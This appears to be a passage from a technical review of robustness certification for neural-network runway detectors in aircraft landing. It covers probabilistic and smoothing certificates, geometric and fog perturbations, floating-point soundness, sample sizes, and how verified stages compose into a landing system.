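Liu and colleagues calculate that scenario optimisation would need over 11 million samples, but they assume a separate IoU limit for each of the 25,200 boxes. A certificate for one object needs only one number, the best IoU among the boxes of the right class that survive NMS. The output region makes the result more cautious without raising the guaranteed share of perturbations.

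### Rare and deliberate perturbations

A detector can meet the 98 per cent guarantee and still miss the object on one random perturbation in fifty. If a camera takes 30 images a second, each with fresh noise, this rate means a failure every 1.7 seconds on average. Aviation authorities expect far lower failure rates.

Random sampling also gives almost no information about deliberately chosen perturbations. In a weighted sum of n pixel values whose weights all have the same size w, the worst perturbation moves every value by ε in the most harmful direction and changes the sum by nwε. Under uniform noise the changes mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is only wε√(n/3). The worst case is therefore √(3n) standard deviations from the mean, or 1,920 for a 640 × 640 colour image. Attacks on detectors exploit the same effect, although a detector is not a weighted sum.

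Lébé and colleagues tested FCOS, a detector without anchor boxes, on runway images from LARD. An attack with ‖δ‖ = 1 reduced its average precision from 96.5 to 2.2 per cent. For comparison, random noise of up to 1/255 on a 640 × 640 colour image typically has ‖δ‖ of about 2.5.

Liu and colleagues intend their method for realistic noise, such as sensor noise, rather than attacks. They argue that high-probability robustness is acceptable in practice and that demanding robustness to every perturbation often makes a network perform much worse.

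### IoU limits above the attack results

A worst-case lower limit on IoU cannot exceed the IoU that an attack reaches. Liu and colleagues compared their limits with the results of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image step by step to worsen the detector's output while staying within the permitted radius. For YOLOv8m at 2/255 and t = 0.5, the average absolute difference was 0.53. They treat smaller differences as a sign of tighter limits, but an absolute difference does not show which value is higher.

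The published figures imply that some of the limits are above the attack results. Suppose that none were:

- The 343 certified objects have limits of at least 0.5, so each could differ from the attack result by at most 0.5.
- Another 162 objects failed the random test and received no certificate. PGD should reach an IoU below 0.5 for these too, so their differences would also be below 0.5.
- The remaining 22 objects could differ by up to 1.

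The average over all 527 objects would then be at most 0.52, below the reported 0.53, and even 0.52 would require every certified box to stay perfect under PGD. A more natural explanation is that PGD made many objects disappear, giving an IoU of 0, although their certificates guaranteed at least 0.5.

The baseline results support the same conclusion. The baseline apparently takes the lowest IoU from a million random samples, so its limits should usually be higher than those from the new method's more conservative output region. It is also further from the PGD results, with a difference of 0.59, whereas it would be closer if both sets of limits were below them. The usual order, from highest to lowest, must therefore be the baseline, the new method and PGD.

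The size of the gap is less certain. An ablation study in the same paper gives differences of only 0.07 to 0.16 for the new method and 0.37 to 0.48 for the baseline, though the order is the same.

### Are the certificates sound?

Brückner and colleagues write, without giving an example, that this verifier "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". They are right if the property is that the detector finds the object under every permitted perturbation, because PGD can break certified detections. But Liu and colleagues state that PAC methods give no deterministic guarantee. Their claim is about a share of random perturbations, so a successful attack does not refute it.

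The words "even for small models" are harder to justify, because Liu and colleagues describe a version for small ReLU networks that uses linear relaxation instead of sampling to decide which outputs to remove. They applied it to the runway network of Cohen and colleagues and report using sound verification throughout.

However, the printed pseudocode for the NMS step has a gap that would affect even the probabilistic claim. It checks a candidate only against rivals whose class is uncertain, and omits those that certainly have the right class. Suppose a candidate has an IoU of 0.6 with the ground-truth box, and a higher-scoring rival of the same class overlaps the candidate heavily but has an IoU of only 0.4 with the ground truth. NMS keeps the rival and discards the candidate, so the detector misses the object at t = 0.5, but the pseudocode returns "safe". The paper's mathematical definition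 includes such rivals, so the omission may be only a misprint. The low false positive rates suggest that any such error in the actual program rarely affected the results.

### Median smoothing

Sampling can also support a guarantee against every small perturbation if engineers modify the detector. Randomised smoothing, a method for classifiers, adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the most common label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that a clear lead for one class under this noise implies a guarantee for every perturbation up to a certain length. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one, as *Position* (2025) also points out.

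Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) extended this idea to detectors in *Detection as Regression*. They run the detector on many noisy copies of the image and take the median of each box coordinate, because a few extreme predictions can shift a mean far but hardly affect a median.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and let ‖δ‖ be less than ε. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, but if ε is not much larger than σ, the old and new clouds overlap. The new median must therefore lie between two percentiles of the old values,

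Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Chiang and colleagues used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If the noisy values of a left edge followed a normal distribution around pixel 40 with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the median would stay between 35.7 and 44.3.

They estimate the percentiles from 2,000 noisy copies. To be 99.999 per cent confident of each limit, they have to use more extreme values than the estimated percentiles, roughly the 100th and 1,900th of the sorted values. They then compute the lowest IoU over the 16 vertices of the coordinate intervals, the same rule that Cohen and colleagues published as Optimal_IoU four years later.

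The number and order of a detector's boxes can change from one noisy copy to the next, so the method also has to match boxes across copies. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position and group them by label and by cell of a 3 × 3 grid, so that a missing box affects only its own group. They also put a denoising network in front of the detector. Without it, average precision after smoothing fell from 32.0 to 9.5 per cent.

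On 5,000 COCO images, YOLOv3 had an average precision of 48.7 per cent before smoothing and about 32 per cent after it, but the certified average precision was only about 4.2 per cent. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered recall by just 1.1 per cent, so the certificates probably understate its robustness considerably.

The certificate applies to the smoothed detector, so the system must also run the network 2,000 times per image in operation. Lébé and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle wherever delay matters. At 10 milliseconds per run, one detection would take 20 seconds, during which an airliner on approach covers more than a kilometre.

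Liu and colleagues compared their method with median smoothing on 50 COCO images, using YOLO11x and Gaussian noise. At the higher noise level and t = 0.7, their IoU limits differed from the PGD results by 0.47 on average, while those from median smoothing differed by 0.53. All the objects certified by their method passed the random test, as did 97 per cent of those certified by median smoothing.

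This comparison provides little evidence about median smoothing as a defence against attacks, because the noise was about 100 to 200 times weaker than in the 2020 experiments. At the lower noise level, σ was 1/765. Liu and colleagues calculate that certifying a perturbation of length 2/255 at that level would take about 3.9 billion samples. That length is six times σ, so the method has to estimate a percentile near one in a billion. A perturbation of that length is equivalent to changing a single colour value by only two grey levels.

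### Guarantees over new images

PAC verification and median smoothing both start from one known image. Other methods treat the image itself as random.

| Method | Detector it certifies | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation, with or without splitting | the original | every image in one perturbation set |
| PAC verification | the original | a share of random perturbations of one image, with a stated confidence |
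| Median smoothing | a smoothed version | every perturbation of one image up to a given length, with a stated confidence |
| Conformal prediction | the original with adjusted output | a share of objects in new images that resemble the calibration images |

*Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) applies conformal prediction to YOLOv11n, a small pretrained detector. The method adjusts how many of the detector's ranked boxes to report, and the reported boxes may miss, on average, up to 10 per cent of objects in new images. This average does not show how the detector responds to noise on any particular image.

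In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) randomly sample inputs to a classifier, test robustness around each one and infer a probabilistic guarantee for the whole classifier. The local test can be an attack or a bound-propagation tool, and the number of samples required does not depend on the size of the input. Liu and colleagues list combining PAC verification with attacks as future work. For a full-size detector, a worst-case guarantee around each sampled image would still require a verifier that can handle the whole network.

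## Studies of the assumptions: realistic perturbations, rounding and sample size

A proof that a detector's boxes are stable is relevant to a landing aircraft only if the perturbations it covers resemble those in real camera images, the computed bounds hold on the aircraft's computer, and the verified images represent the approaches the aircraft will fly. Researchers have examined all three assumptions, though mostly on image classifiers.

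### Changes a camera meets

| Change | What varies | Does the runway's box move? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | every pixel value separately | no |
| Brightness or contrast | one number for the whole image | no |
| Motion blur | length and direction of the smear | its edges spread |
| Camera rotation | up to three angles | yes |
| Aircraft movement | position | yes, and its shape changes |
| Fog | density, with an effect that grows with distance | no |
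| Glare or raindrops | place, size and shape of each patch | no |

The 2024 runway proofs and the later proofs for SSD and YOLO cover only the first three rows, but the other rows also matter. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) reviews studies in which bad weather made detectors much less accurate, and others in which small rotations and shifts made networks fail.

A noise certificate gives almost no protection against movement. Suppose a white runway marking has a pixel value of 0.9 and the tarmac beside it has 0.3. If the image shifts by s pixels, a pixel at the border changes by 0.6s. Cohen and colleagues certified nearly all their runway images against noise of 0.0004, but at this border a change of that size corresponds to a shift of less than a thousandth of a pixel. A typical LARD 2.0 scenario has a field of view of 60 degrees, so if the image is 256 pixels wide, turning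 the camera by one degree moves the centre of the picture by almost four pixels.

Fog resembles a loss of contrast, but it affects distant objects more. A common model mixes each pixel with a uniform grey A:

x = e^(−kD) · x0 + (1 − e^(−kD)) · A,

where D is the distance to whatever the pixel shows and k is the density of the fog. Take the earlier runway, which stretches from 2,000 to 3,500 metres ahead. In haze with a visibility of about 6 kilometres (k = 1/2000 per metre), the near end keeps 37 per cent of its contrast and the far end 17 per cent. A contrast proof does not cover this, because it multiplies every pixel by the same factor.

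Glare and raindrops are harder to describe. Glare can push pixels to their maximum value, which erases whatever was behind it, and no short list of numbers describes every pattern of drops on a lens. Test images of these conditions are also scarce. Bougacha and colleagues included only good weather in LARD 2.0, although two of their sources, X-Plane and Flight Simulator, can simulate other conditions.

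### Bounding a rotation

A brightness change moves an image along a straight line, x0 + αd. Rotation also has one parameter, the angle θ, but pixel values change nonlinearly with it. To compute a pixel of the rotated image, a program rotates the pixel's position back into the original image. This position usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest. As the angle grows, the weights change and different pixels enter the average.

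Balunović and colleagues introduced the standard way to bound such curves in 2019. Their method, DeepG, encloses each pixel value between two straight lines:

Aθ + B ≤ pixel value ≤ A′θ + B′.

All the lines depend on the same θ, so a tool such as CROWN can keep track of how the pixels change together. DeepG finds the lower line in three steps, and the upper line in the same way:

1. It computes the pixel value at a sample of angles and fits the line that stays below all of them with the smallest average gap.
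2. It computes a Lipschitz constant for the gap, which limits how fast the gap can change between sampled angles.
3. It divides the range into pieces, measures the gap in the middle of each, and lowers the line enough to allow for the angles in between.

Suppose the gap changes by at most 0.05 per degree and the range is one degree wide. If the range is split into 250 equal pieces, every angle is within 0.002 degrees of the middle of its piece. The gap at any angle is therefore at most 0.0001 smaller than at the nearest midpoint, so lowering the line by 0.0001 makes it valid at every angle.

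DeepG is precise but slow, because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel and refines the pieces one at a time. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced both steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The best line always touches at least one sampled point, since otherwise it could move up and reduce the gap, so their version, Super-DeepG, computes the best slope through each sampled point and keeps the line with the smallest average gap.

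The printed formula for the slope appears to have its two cases swapped. If the pixel value is θ² and the samples are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives a line with an average gap of 2, while the best line has an average gap of 1. A program with this error would still be sound, because the third step corrects any line, but its bounds would be looser.

The table compares the two methods on 100 images per task. Each cell gives the percentage of images certified and the time per image. The scaling range is presumably in per cent.

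| Task | Correct before any change | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98%; 211 s | 98%; 0.40 s |
| Digits, shift up to 1 pixel each way | 99% | 98%; 461 s | 98%; 1.3 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65%; 2,390 s | 65%; 7.6 s |
| Small photographs, scaling up to 1 | 79% | 69%; 248 s | 75%; 0.83 s |

Super-DeepG was up to 526 times as fast as DeepG, but it ran on a GPU and DeepG ran on a CPU, so the hardware accounts for part of the speed-up.

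Both methods cut the range of angles into intervals and certify each one. For the digits, Super-DeepG certified 86 per cent with intervals of 6 degrees and 98 per cent with intervals of 1 degree. PWL, a competing method with a tighter description of the rotated images, reached 91 per cent at 6 degrees but took 28 seconds per image. As with the IoU bounds for SSD, finer splitting made up for a looser bound.

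Plain intervals are faster still, but they work well only on networks trained for them. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) presents an interval-based verifier, FGV, that was 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use during training. On networks trained this way, Super-DeepG and FGV certify similar shares. But on the CIFAR-10 network in the table, FGV never certified more than 23 per cent, even with intervals of two millionths of a degree.

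### From rotated photographs to a moving camera

Super-DeepG so far covers only classification. Cohen and colleagues developed it with runway detection in mind and name object detection as the next step. They built it as an auto_LiRPA layer that engineers place in front of the network, so it could in principle bound a detector's four coordinates in the same way. But the images would be much larger than those in the tests, which came from CIFAR-10, at 32 × 32 pixels, and, at the largest, from TinyImageNet, which also contains small photographs. On an ordinary TinyImageNet classifier, Super-DeepG certified 18 per cent of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees.

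Rotating a photograph also differs slightly from rolling a camera. The interpolation formula treats everything outside the original picture as black, so the rotated image has black corners where a real camera would capture more landscape. Rendering a wider scene and cropping it after the rotation would solve this.

Forward movement is a bigger problem. When the aircraft flies 100 metres closer to the runway in the earlier example, the distance to the near end falls from 2,000 to 1,900 metres, and that end grows by 5.3 per cent in the image. The distance to the far end falls from 3,500 to 3,400 metres, and that end grows by only 2.9 per cent. No single scaling factor describes this change, so a proof for uniform scaling does not cover it.

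Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, avoid resampled photographs by rendering the scene afresh in CARLA, a driving simulator. They certify systems that combine a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, while the car in front rotates or moves further away. The method is a form of median smoothing. It computes percentiles of the noisy outputs at a grid of angles or distances, then widens them to cover the gaps between grid points. Let M_x be the largest distance between any rendered image and the nearest one on the grid, and σ_x the standard deviation of the noise added to the image. M_p and σ_p are the same quantities for the laser points. The smoothed median then stays between the percentiles

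Φ(−s) and Φ(s),  where s = √(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²).

If both ratios are 1, these are about the 8th and 92nd percentiles. For rotation, the best certified detection rate was 100 per cent, and the best certified result for IoU was 53 per cent.

These certificates apply to the smoothed system and depend on samples. They also assume that, within a small enough interval of angles, the image differs most at the ends. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption by experiment but did not prove it. DeepG's Lipschitz constant makes such an assumption unnecessary, but computing it requires a formula for the transformation, which a simulator does not provide.

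The same techniques might work for fog. Once the distances in a scene are known, the fog model has one free parameter, k, and each pixel's value follows a smooth curve as k changes. A verifier could enclose that curve between two lines, as DeepG does for rotation.

### A ground-truth box that moves with the image

A geometric certificate for a detector needs a ground-truth box that moves with the image, as Rossetti proposes in the *VerifIoU* post. If g(x0, κ) is the image after a movement κ from the permitted range K, the property to prove is

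min over κ in K of IoU(b1(g(x0, κ)), b_gt(κ)) ≥ t.

Keeping the old label rather than updating it makes a large difference for a slender object. Suppose a runway fills a vertical strip 4 pixels wide and 40 high, and the image rotates around its centre. The correct box is the axis-aligned one around the strip's rotated corners.

| Rotation | Correct box | IoU between the correct box and the old label |
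|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.0 × 40.0 | 1.00 |
| 5° | 7.5 × 40.2 | 0.53 |
| 10° | 10.9 × 40.1 | 0.37 |

If the label stayed fixed, a perfect detector would fail at t = 0.5 after a rotation of 10 degrees. In LARD 2.0, the aircraft may roll by up to 30 degrees at the start of the approach and still by up to 10 degrees in the last 2.5 kilometres.

Splitting the range of angles makes the new property fairly easy to check. Between 5 and 6 degrees, the correct box widens only from 7.5 to 8.2 pixels, so narrow intervals can describe its edges. IoU is symmetric in its two boxes, so the rule about vertices also applies to the ground-truth coordinates, and the lowest IoU occurs at one of 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of boxes. If the predicted box always coincided with the true one, treating their intervals as independent would give a lower bound of about 0.92 instead of 1. Shorter intervals would reduce this gap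 further.

Motion blur raises a milder version of the problem. The blur that Brückner and colleagues tested has a kernel 5 pixels wide, so at full strength it can spread a 10-pixel-wide runway over 14 pixels. The ground truth is still the sharp outline, so a detector that boxed the whole smear, with the top and bottom edges correct, would have an IoU of 10/14, or about 0.71.

### Rounding on the deployed machine

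The theory of bound propagation treats a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after nearly every operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The order of operations also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

Rounding can even invalidate the basic rules of IBP. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which always increases in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A verifier that evaluates only the two ends of an interval could therefore miss the true maximum.

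Rounding errors of this size rarely matter for a detector. An extra uncertainty of 0.001 pixels in every edge of a 40 by 20 box lowers the minimum IoU by about 0.00015. A certificate with a computed minimum IoU of 0.72 would still hold, and only one that barely exceeded the threshold would be in doubt. This assumes that the rounding errors are small, which a verifier that works in real arithmetic does not check.

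Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this omission matters for classifiers. The certifier accepts an image if the winning class leads every other class by a margin m greater than Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin and ε is the permitted length of the perturbation. Its code has been formally proven correct and computes in exact fractions, so only the network's own rounding could cause a false certificate.

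Murray found false certificates for all three networks he attacked, but only for perturbations of length 0.000002 or less. At the usual sizes, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search of ordinary 8-bit images found none. He then altered the weights. In the MNIST network, he added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. These changes almost cancel in real arithmetic, but the large intermediate values magnify rounding errors about a million times. Accuracy stayed at 98.3 per cent and the certifier accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images, but 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to two other networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

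His remedy is to compute a limit E on the total effect of rounding and require

m − Lε − E > 0.

This rejected all the false certificates Murray had found, but it also reduced the share of images certified. On MNIST, the share fell only from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent, though using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raised it to 33.0 per cent. A similar correction for a detector would widen each coordinate interval by a bound on its rounding error before computing the IoU. Murray's program handles only fully connected ReLU classifiers, so it would need to be extended for a convolutional detector.

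The environment in which a network runs can also change its output, even when its weights stay the same. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with a hidden neuron that adds very large and very small numbers, so its output depends on the order or precision of the computation. In one network, this neuron switches the classifier to wrong answers. On the same graphics card with the same software, that network's accuracy was 98.11 per cent when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11 per cent when it processed one.

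All the verifiers they tested detected that network, but each missed at least two of the four types of network they built. Beta-CROWN, the core of alpha-beta-CROWN, missed a network that misbehaved in one of the eight environments they tried and another that failed at a different precision from the verifier's own. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the ideal network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs. They prove that IBP has practical soundness if the deployed computer performs its operations in a fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. An aircraft computer could meet these conditions more easily than a graphics card that reorders sums to save time.

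These attacks require someone to plant the fault, so they are not evidence that the published runway certificates are false. They show that a certificate applies only to a particular combination of weights, software and hardware. Reduced precision makes this issue more pressing, even without tampering. When Murray ran his unaltered networks in 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared for perturbations of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic, and his own sound certifier could not certify anything. Chips designed for neural networks often use 16 or even 8 bits.

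Verifying the program itself would avoid the gap between the mathematical model and the code that runs, but current tools are far from able to do this. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases, a wrong one in 3 per cent and none in the rest. The largest network had 170,000 parameters, about a hundredth as many as the 2024 runway network. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a more promising route, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

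### How far 36 images reach

The best noise result for runways was a certified box accuracy of 97.2 per cent, which fits 35 of 36 images. If the 36 were a random sample, an exact binomial interval gives the range of true shares p that are compatible with this result. Its lower end is the p for which 35 or more successes have a probability of 2.5 per cent:

36p³⁵(1 − p) + p³⁶ = 0.025,  so p = 0.855.

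At the upper end, the probability of 35 or fewer successes is 2.5 per cent, so 1 − p³⁶ = 0.025 and p = 0.999. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 85.5 to 99.9 per cent.

| Result | Share certified | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 35 of 36 | 97.2% | 85.5 to 99.9% |
| 35 of 40, counting the four missing images as failures | 87.5% | 73.2 to 95.8% |
| 50 of 50, the best result for YOLOv3 | 100% | 92.9 to 100% |

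The second row matters because an aircraft cannot leave out the images that its detector gets wrong. Brückner and colleagues left such images out, and Cohen and colleagues probably did too. Murray instead reports the share of all test images that are both correctly classified and certified. On CIFAR-10, this was 36.0 per cent in real arithmetic, compared with 46.1 per cent certified whether or not they were classified correctly.

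Even the wider interval applies only to images like those in the sample, which were synthetic views of one airport in Reykjavík in clear weather. The forty images show the same runway, with the same markings, surroundings and quality of satellite photographs, so they are not forty independent tests of landing. For airports in general they are a sample of one, and one success in one trial gives a 95 per cent interval from 2.5 to 100 per cent.

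The sample also covers only part of an approach. Its distances run from about 600 metres to 2 kilometres, roughly a quarter of LARD 2.0's range of 280 metres to 6 kilometres. It leaves out the most distant views, which are the hardest to certify.

Certifying more images would narrow the interval but would not amount to a proof about the whole landing approach, because each certificate covers only one image and perturbations of it. Close to the runway, LARD 2.0 allows a range of 37 degrees in yaw and 20 degrees each in pitch and roll. Even if each proof covered one degree of every angle, a verifier would need 37 × 20 × 20 = 14,800 proofs for a single position at a single airport.

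A broader sample is a more realistic goal. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026), a study of detecting runway edges and corners, uses real photographs taken by day and night in various weather. Its test set has 683 images from 38 approaches to ten airports, none of which appear in the training data. Because images from one approach resemble each other, the number of airports and approaches is a better measure of the strength of the evidence than the number of images.

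LARD 2.0 would allow a better sampling design for certification with no new data. If an engineer picked one random image from each of its 260 airports and certified them all, the true certified share for airports of this kind would be at least 98.9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This result would not extend to small airfields, because Bougacha and colleagues started from the 300 busiest airports in the world and removed those with poor satellite images. It also would not cover any airport at night or in fog.

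## Studies of the landing system, and what aviation rules ask for

A certified box affects a landing only through the stages that follow it: the crop, the network that finds the runway's corners, the pose calculation and the controller that steers the aircraft. Researchers have verified some of these stages separately and, in much simpler settings, the whole loop. Regulators also look at the whole system, and they expect some evidence that a proof about a box cannot provide.

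### Venus on two Boeing networks

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021) applied the exact verifier Venus to two aircraft networks that Boeing had developed for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Neither network detects runways, and researchers applied Venus to runway boxes only later.

One network labels photographs of objects on the ground as "vehicle", "person" or something new if neither score is high enough. It draws no boxes, although the paper calls it an object detection system. It takes 255 × 255 colour images and has about 100,000 neurons. Kouvaros and colleagues checked whether white noise could change the label on 20 images that the network had classified correctly, with a limit of two hours per image.

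| Noise | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Each proof took over 40 minutes on average.

The other network has eight inputs: the position, heading and speed of the landing aircraft and of another vehicle near the runway. It estimates the probability of a collision, and the system aborts the landing if the estimate exceeds 0.75. Venus could not handle the sigmoid function at the network's output, so Kouvaros and colleagues applied the threshold to the sigmoid's input, z, instead. The sigmoid of z exceeds 0.75 exactly when z exceeds ln 3, or about 1.1, and this condition is linear in z.

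With so few inputs, every query took less than a second. For 50 safe situations, Venus proved that no perturbation of up to 1.5 in each input would trigger an abort. For 50 situations that ended in a collision, it proved that the network would still output an abort in 48 cases at a perturbation of 0.05 and in 45 cases at 1.5. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that the property itself causes some of these failures, because if the other vehicle's position or speed changes enough, there may be no collision and aborting would be wrong. Similarly, a fixed ground-truth box can become incorrect when the camera moves.

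### A network that finds runway key points

Boeing's landing network is closer to the runway detectors. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) analyses a U-Net, a type of network that scores every pixel of an image. It looks for 16 points whose real positions are known: the four corners of the runway, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. The network produces a heatmap for each point, and the system takes the pixel with the highest value. A standard geometric method, Perspective-n-Point (PnP), then calculates the camera pose from which the 16 points would appear at those pixels.

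The network has 75 layers, about 2 million parameters and about 1.6 million nonlinear units. Kouvaros and colleagues had to extend Venus to handle the network's connections that skip layers. To save time, the new version first uses IBP and other fast bounds to identify many ReLUs whose inputs cannot change sign, then applies the tighter, slower method only to the rest.

The property requires all 16 points to stay at exactly the pixels where the network placed them on the original image. This is stricter than box stability in one respect, because a single point moving by one pixel counts as a failure. It is weaker in another, because it does not compare the points with their true positions, so a network that is consistently wrong passes.

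The tests used 20 images, with a limit of three hours for each query.

| Perturbation | Size | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| White noise | 0.0000000000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

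If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels, and a proof for 16 of 20 images is a substantial result for a network of this size. The noise results are much weaker. Noise of 0.00000001 is about 1/400,000 of a grey level. When ordinary 32-bit arithmetic adds this much noise to a pixel brighter than a quarter of the maximum, the sum rounds back to the original value, so for those pixels the proof covers only the original image as the computer stores it.

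The next noise level in the table is 100,000 times larger, so the network's tolerance could lie anywhere in between. Noise did less damage when it was confined to the areas around the key points. At a noise level of 0.01, all the images were robust with neighbourhoods of size 2, but none were with neighbourhoods of size 64. Many of the counterexamples looked the same as the original photographs. Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that the network is likely to introduce errors into the pose estimate in operation.

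The network also works at a very coarse resolution, because the whole photograph is shrunk from 4000 × 3096 to 112 × 112 pixels. With a 60-degree field of view, as in a typical LARD 2.0 scenario, a runway 45 metres wide and 2 kilometres away would be just over two pixels wide. This is a good reason to find the runway first and enlarge that part of the image, as the Daedalean design does.

### Taking the smaller tolerance

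Cohen and colleagues treat the Boeing network as the second stage of such a design and their own box detector as the first. They propose what they call a naive combination, in which the whole system tolerates a perturbation if both stages do. The system's tolerance is therefore the smaller of the two stages' tolerances.

| Perturbation | Images certified | Box stage | Key-point stage | Both together |
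|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| | 0% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Brightness | 100% | 0.002 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| | 90% | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| | 80% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Contrast | 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| | 90% | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

These two networks have never been used together. Boeing's takes the whole photograph and needs no detector, and the two groups tested different images. Even on the same images, the percentages would not combine in this way. If each stage is certified on 80 per cent of the images, the uncertified 20 per cent could be different images for each stage, so both could be certified on as few as 60 per cent.

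A more basic problem would remain even if the second network had been verified on crops, because such a proof adds noise to one fixed crop. In the real pipeline, the same noise also reaches the detector and may move its box, which moves the crop. At the earlier border between a white marking (0.9) and tarmac (0.3), shifting the crop by one pixel changes a pixel value by 0.6, which is 60 million times the noise that the key-point proof covers. Box stability does not prevent such shifts, since at t = 0.5 the box can move sideways by a third of its width.

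Taking the minimum is valid in one special case, when the system rounds the box to whole pixels and the verifier shows that the rounded box is the same for every image in the perturbation set. The crop then always covers the same part of the picture, so each of its pixels changes by at most ε and the proof about the second network applies.

### What a valid composition has to prove

In general, the second proof has to cover every crop that the first stage might produce. Let Ω be the perturbation set of full camera images, and let B be the interval set of boxes that the verifier computes for Ω. Three statements are then enough:

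1. Every box in B, once the system has added its margin, contains the whole runway.
2. For every image x in Ω and every box b in B, the key points that the second network finds in the crop of x around b lie within δ pixels of their true positions in the full image.
3. Whenever all the key points are within δ pixels of their true positions, the calculated pose is accurate enough for the controller.

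Because the verifier is sound, the detector's box lies in B for any image in Ω. The second statement therefore applies to the crop the system actually makes, and the third applies to the resulting points. In this pattern, called assume-guarantee reasoning, each part's guarantee about its output must imply what the next part assumes about its input.

IoU appears in none of the three statements. An IoU certificate can help with the first, because it determines the margin needed to guarantee containment, but the second needs the coordinate intervals themselves.

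The second statement takes the most computation to verify. The detector works on a shrunken image, but the crop comes from the original, which for LARD is about ten times as wide and high. An uncertainty of ±2 pixels in each edge of the detector's box becomes ±20 pixels in the original. Each edge then has 41 possible whole-pixel positions, so one image has 41⁴, or about 2.8 million, possible crops. A verifier could instead treat the crop as a shift and a stretch with four parameters and bound the pixel values with linear functions, as DeepG does for rotations.

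Rounding each edge of the crop outwards to the next multiple of 64 pixels would be a small design change and would help more. An interval 40 pixels wide contains at most one such multiple, so each edge would have at most two possible positions, leaving at most 16 crops to verify. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Kouvaros and colleagues attempt a composition of this kind.

### From images to the aircraft's path

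Accurate pose estimates on every image in a fixed set do not guarantee a safe landing. The controller steers the aircraft using the estimated pose, and the aircraft's new position determines the next image, so a small error can lead to a view that the tests did not include. To prove a property of the landing, a verifier has to analyze this closed loop, from position to image to steering command to next position.

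In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) use geometry to model the camera in a closed-loop landing system. The equations of a perspective camera determine how a runway of known size appears from any position. They write these equations as network layers with hand-set weights and place them in front of the controller, a neural network that turns the image into a steering command. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as input, so ordinary verification tools can analyse it. The brightness layer in front of a runway detector works on the same principle, but here the variable inputs describe the aircraft's position.

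The resulting proofs concern two properties of the flight path. Safety means that the aircraft never enters a forbidden state, and liveness means that it reaches its destination. A box certificate provides neither, but these proofs apply only to a simplified setting. The images are 16 × 16 pixels, and each pixel is either on or off. With a 60-degree field of view, a runway 45 metres wide would be narrower than one pixel beyond about 620 metres. The aircraft flies at constant speed, without wind or camera noise, and the analysis covers only 20 steps. The scene contains only the runway, so there is no motorway or similar object that the controller could mistake for it.

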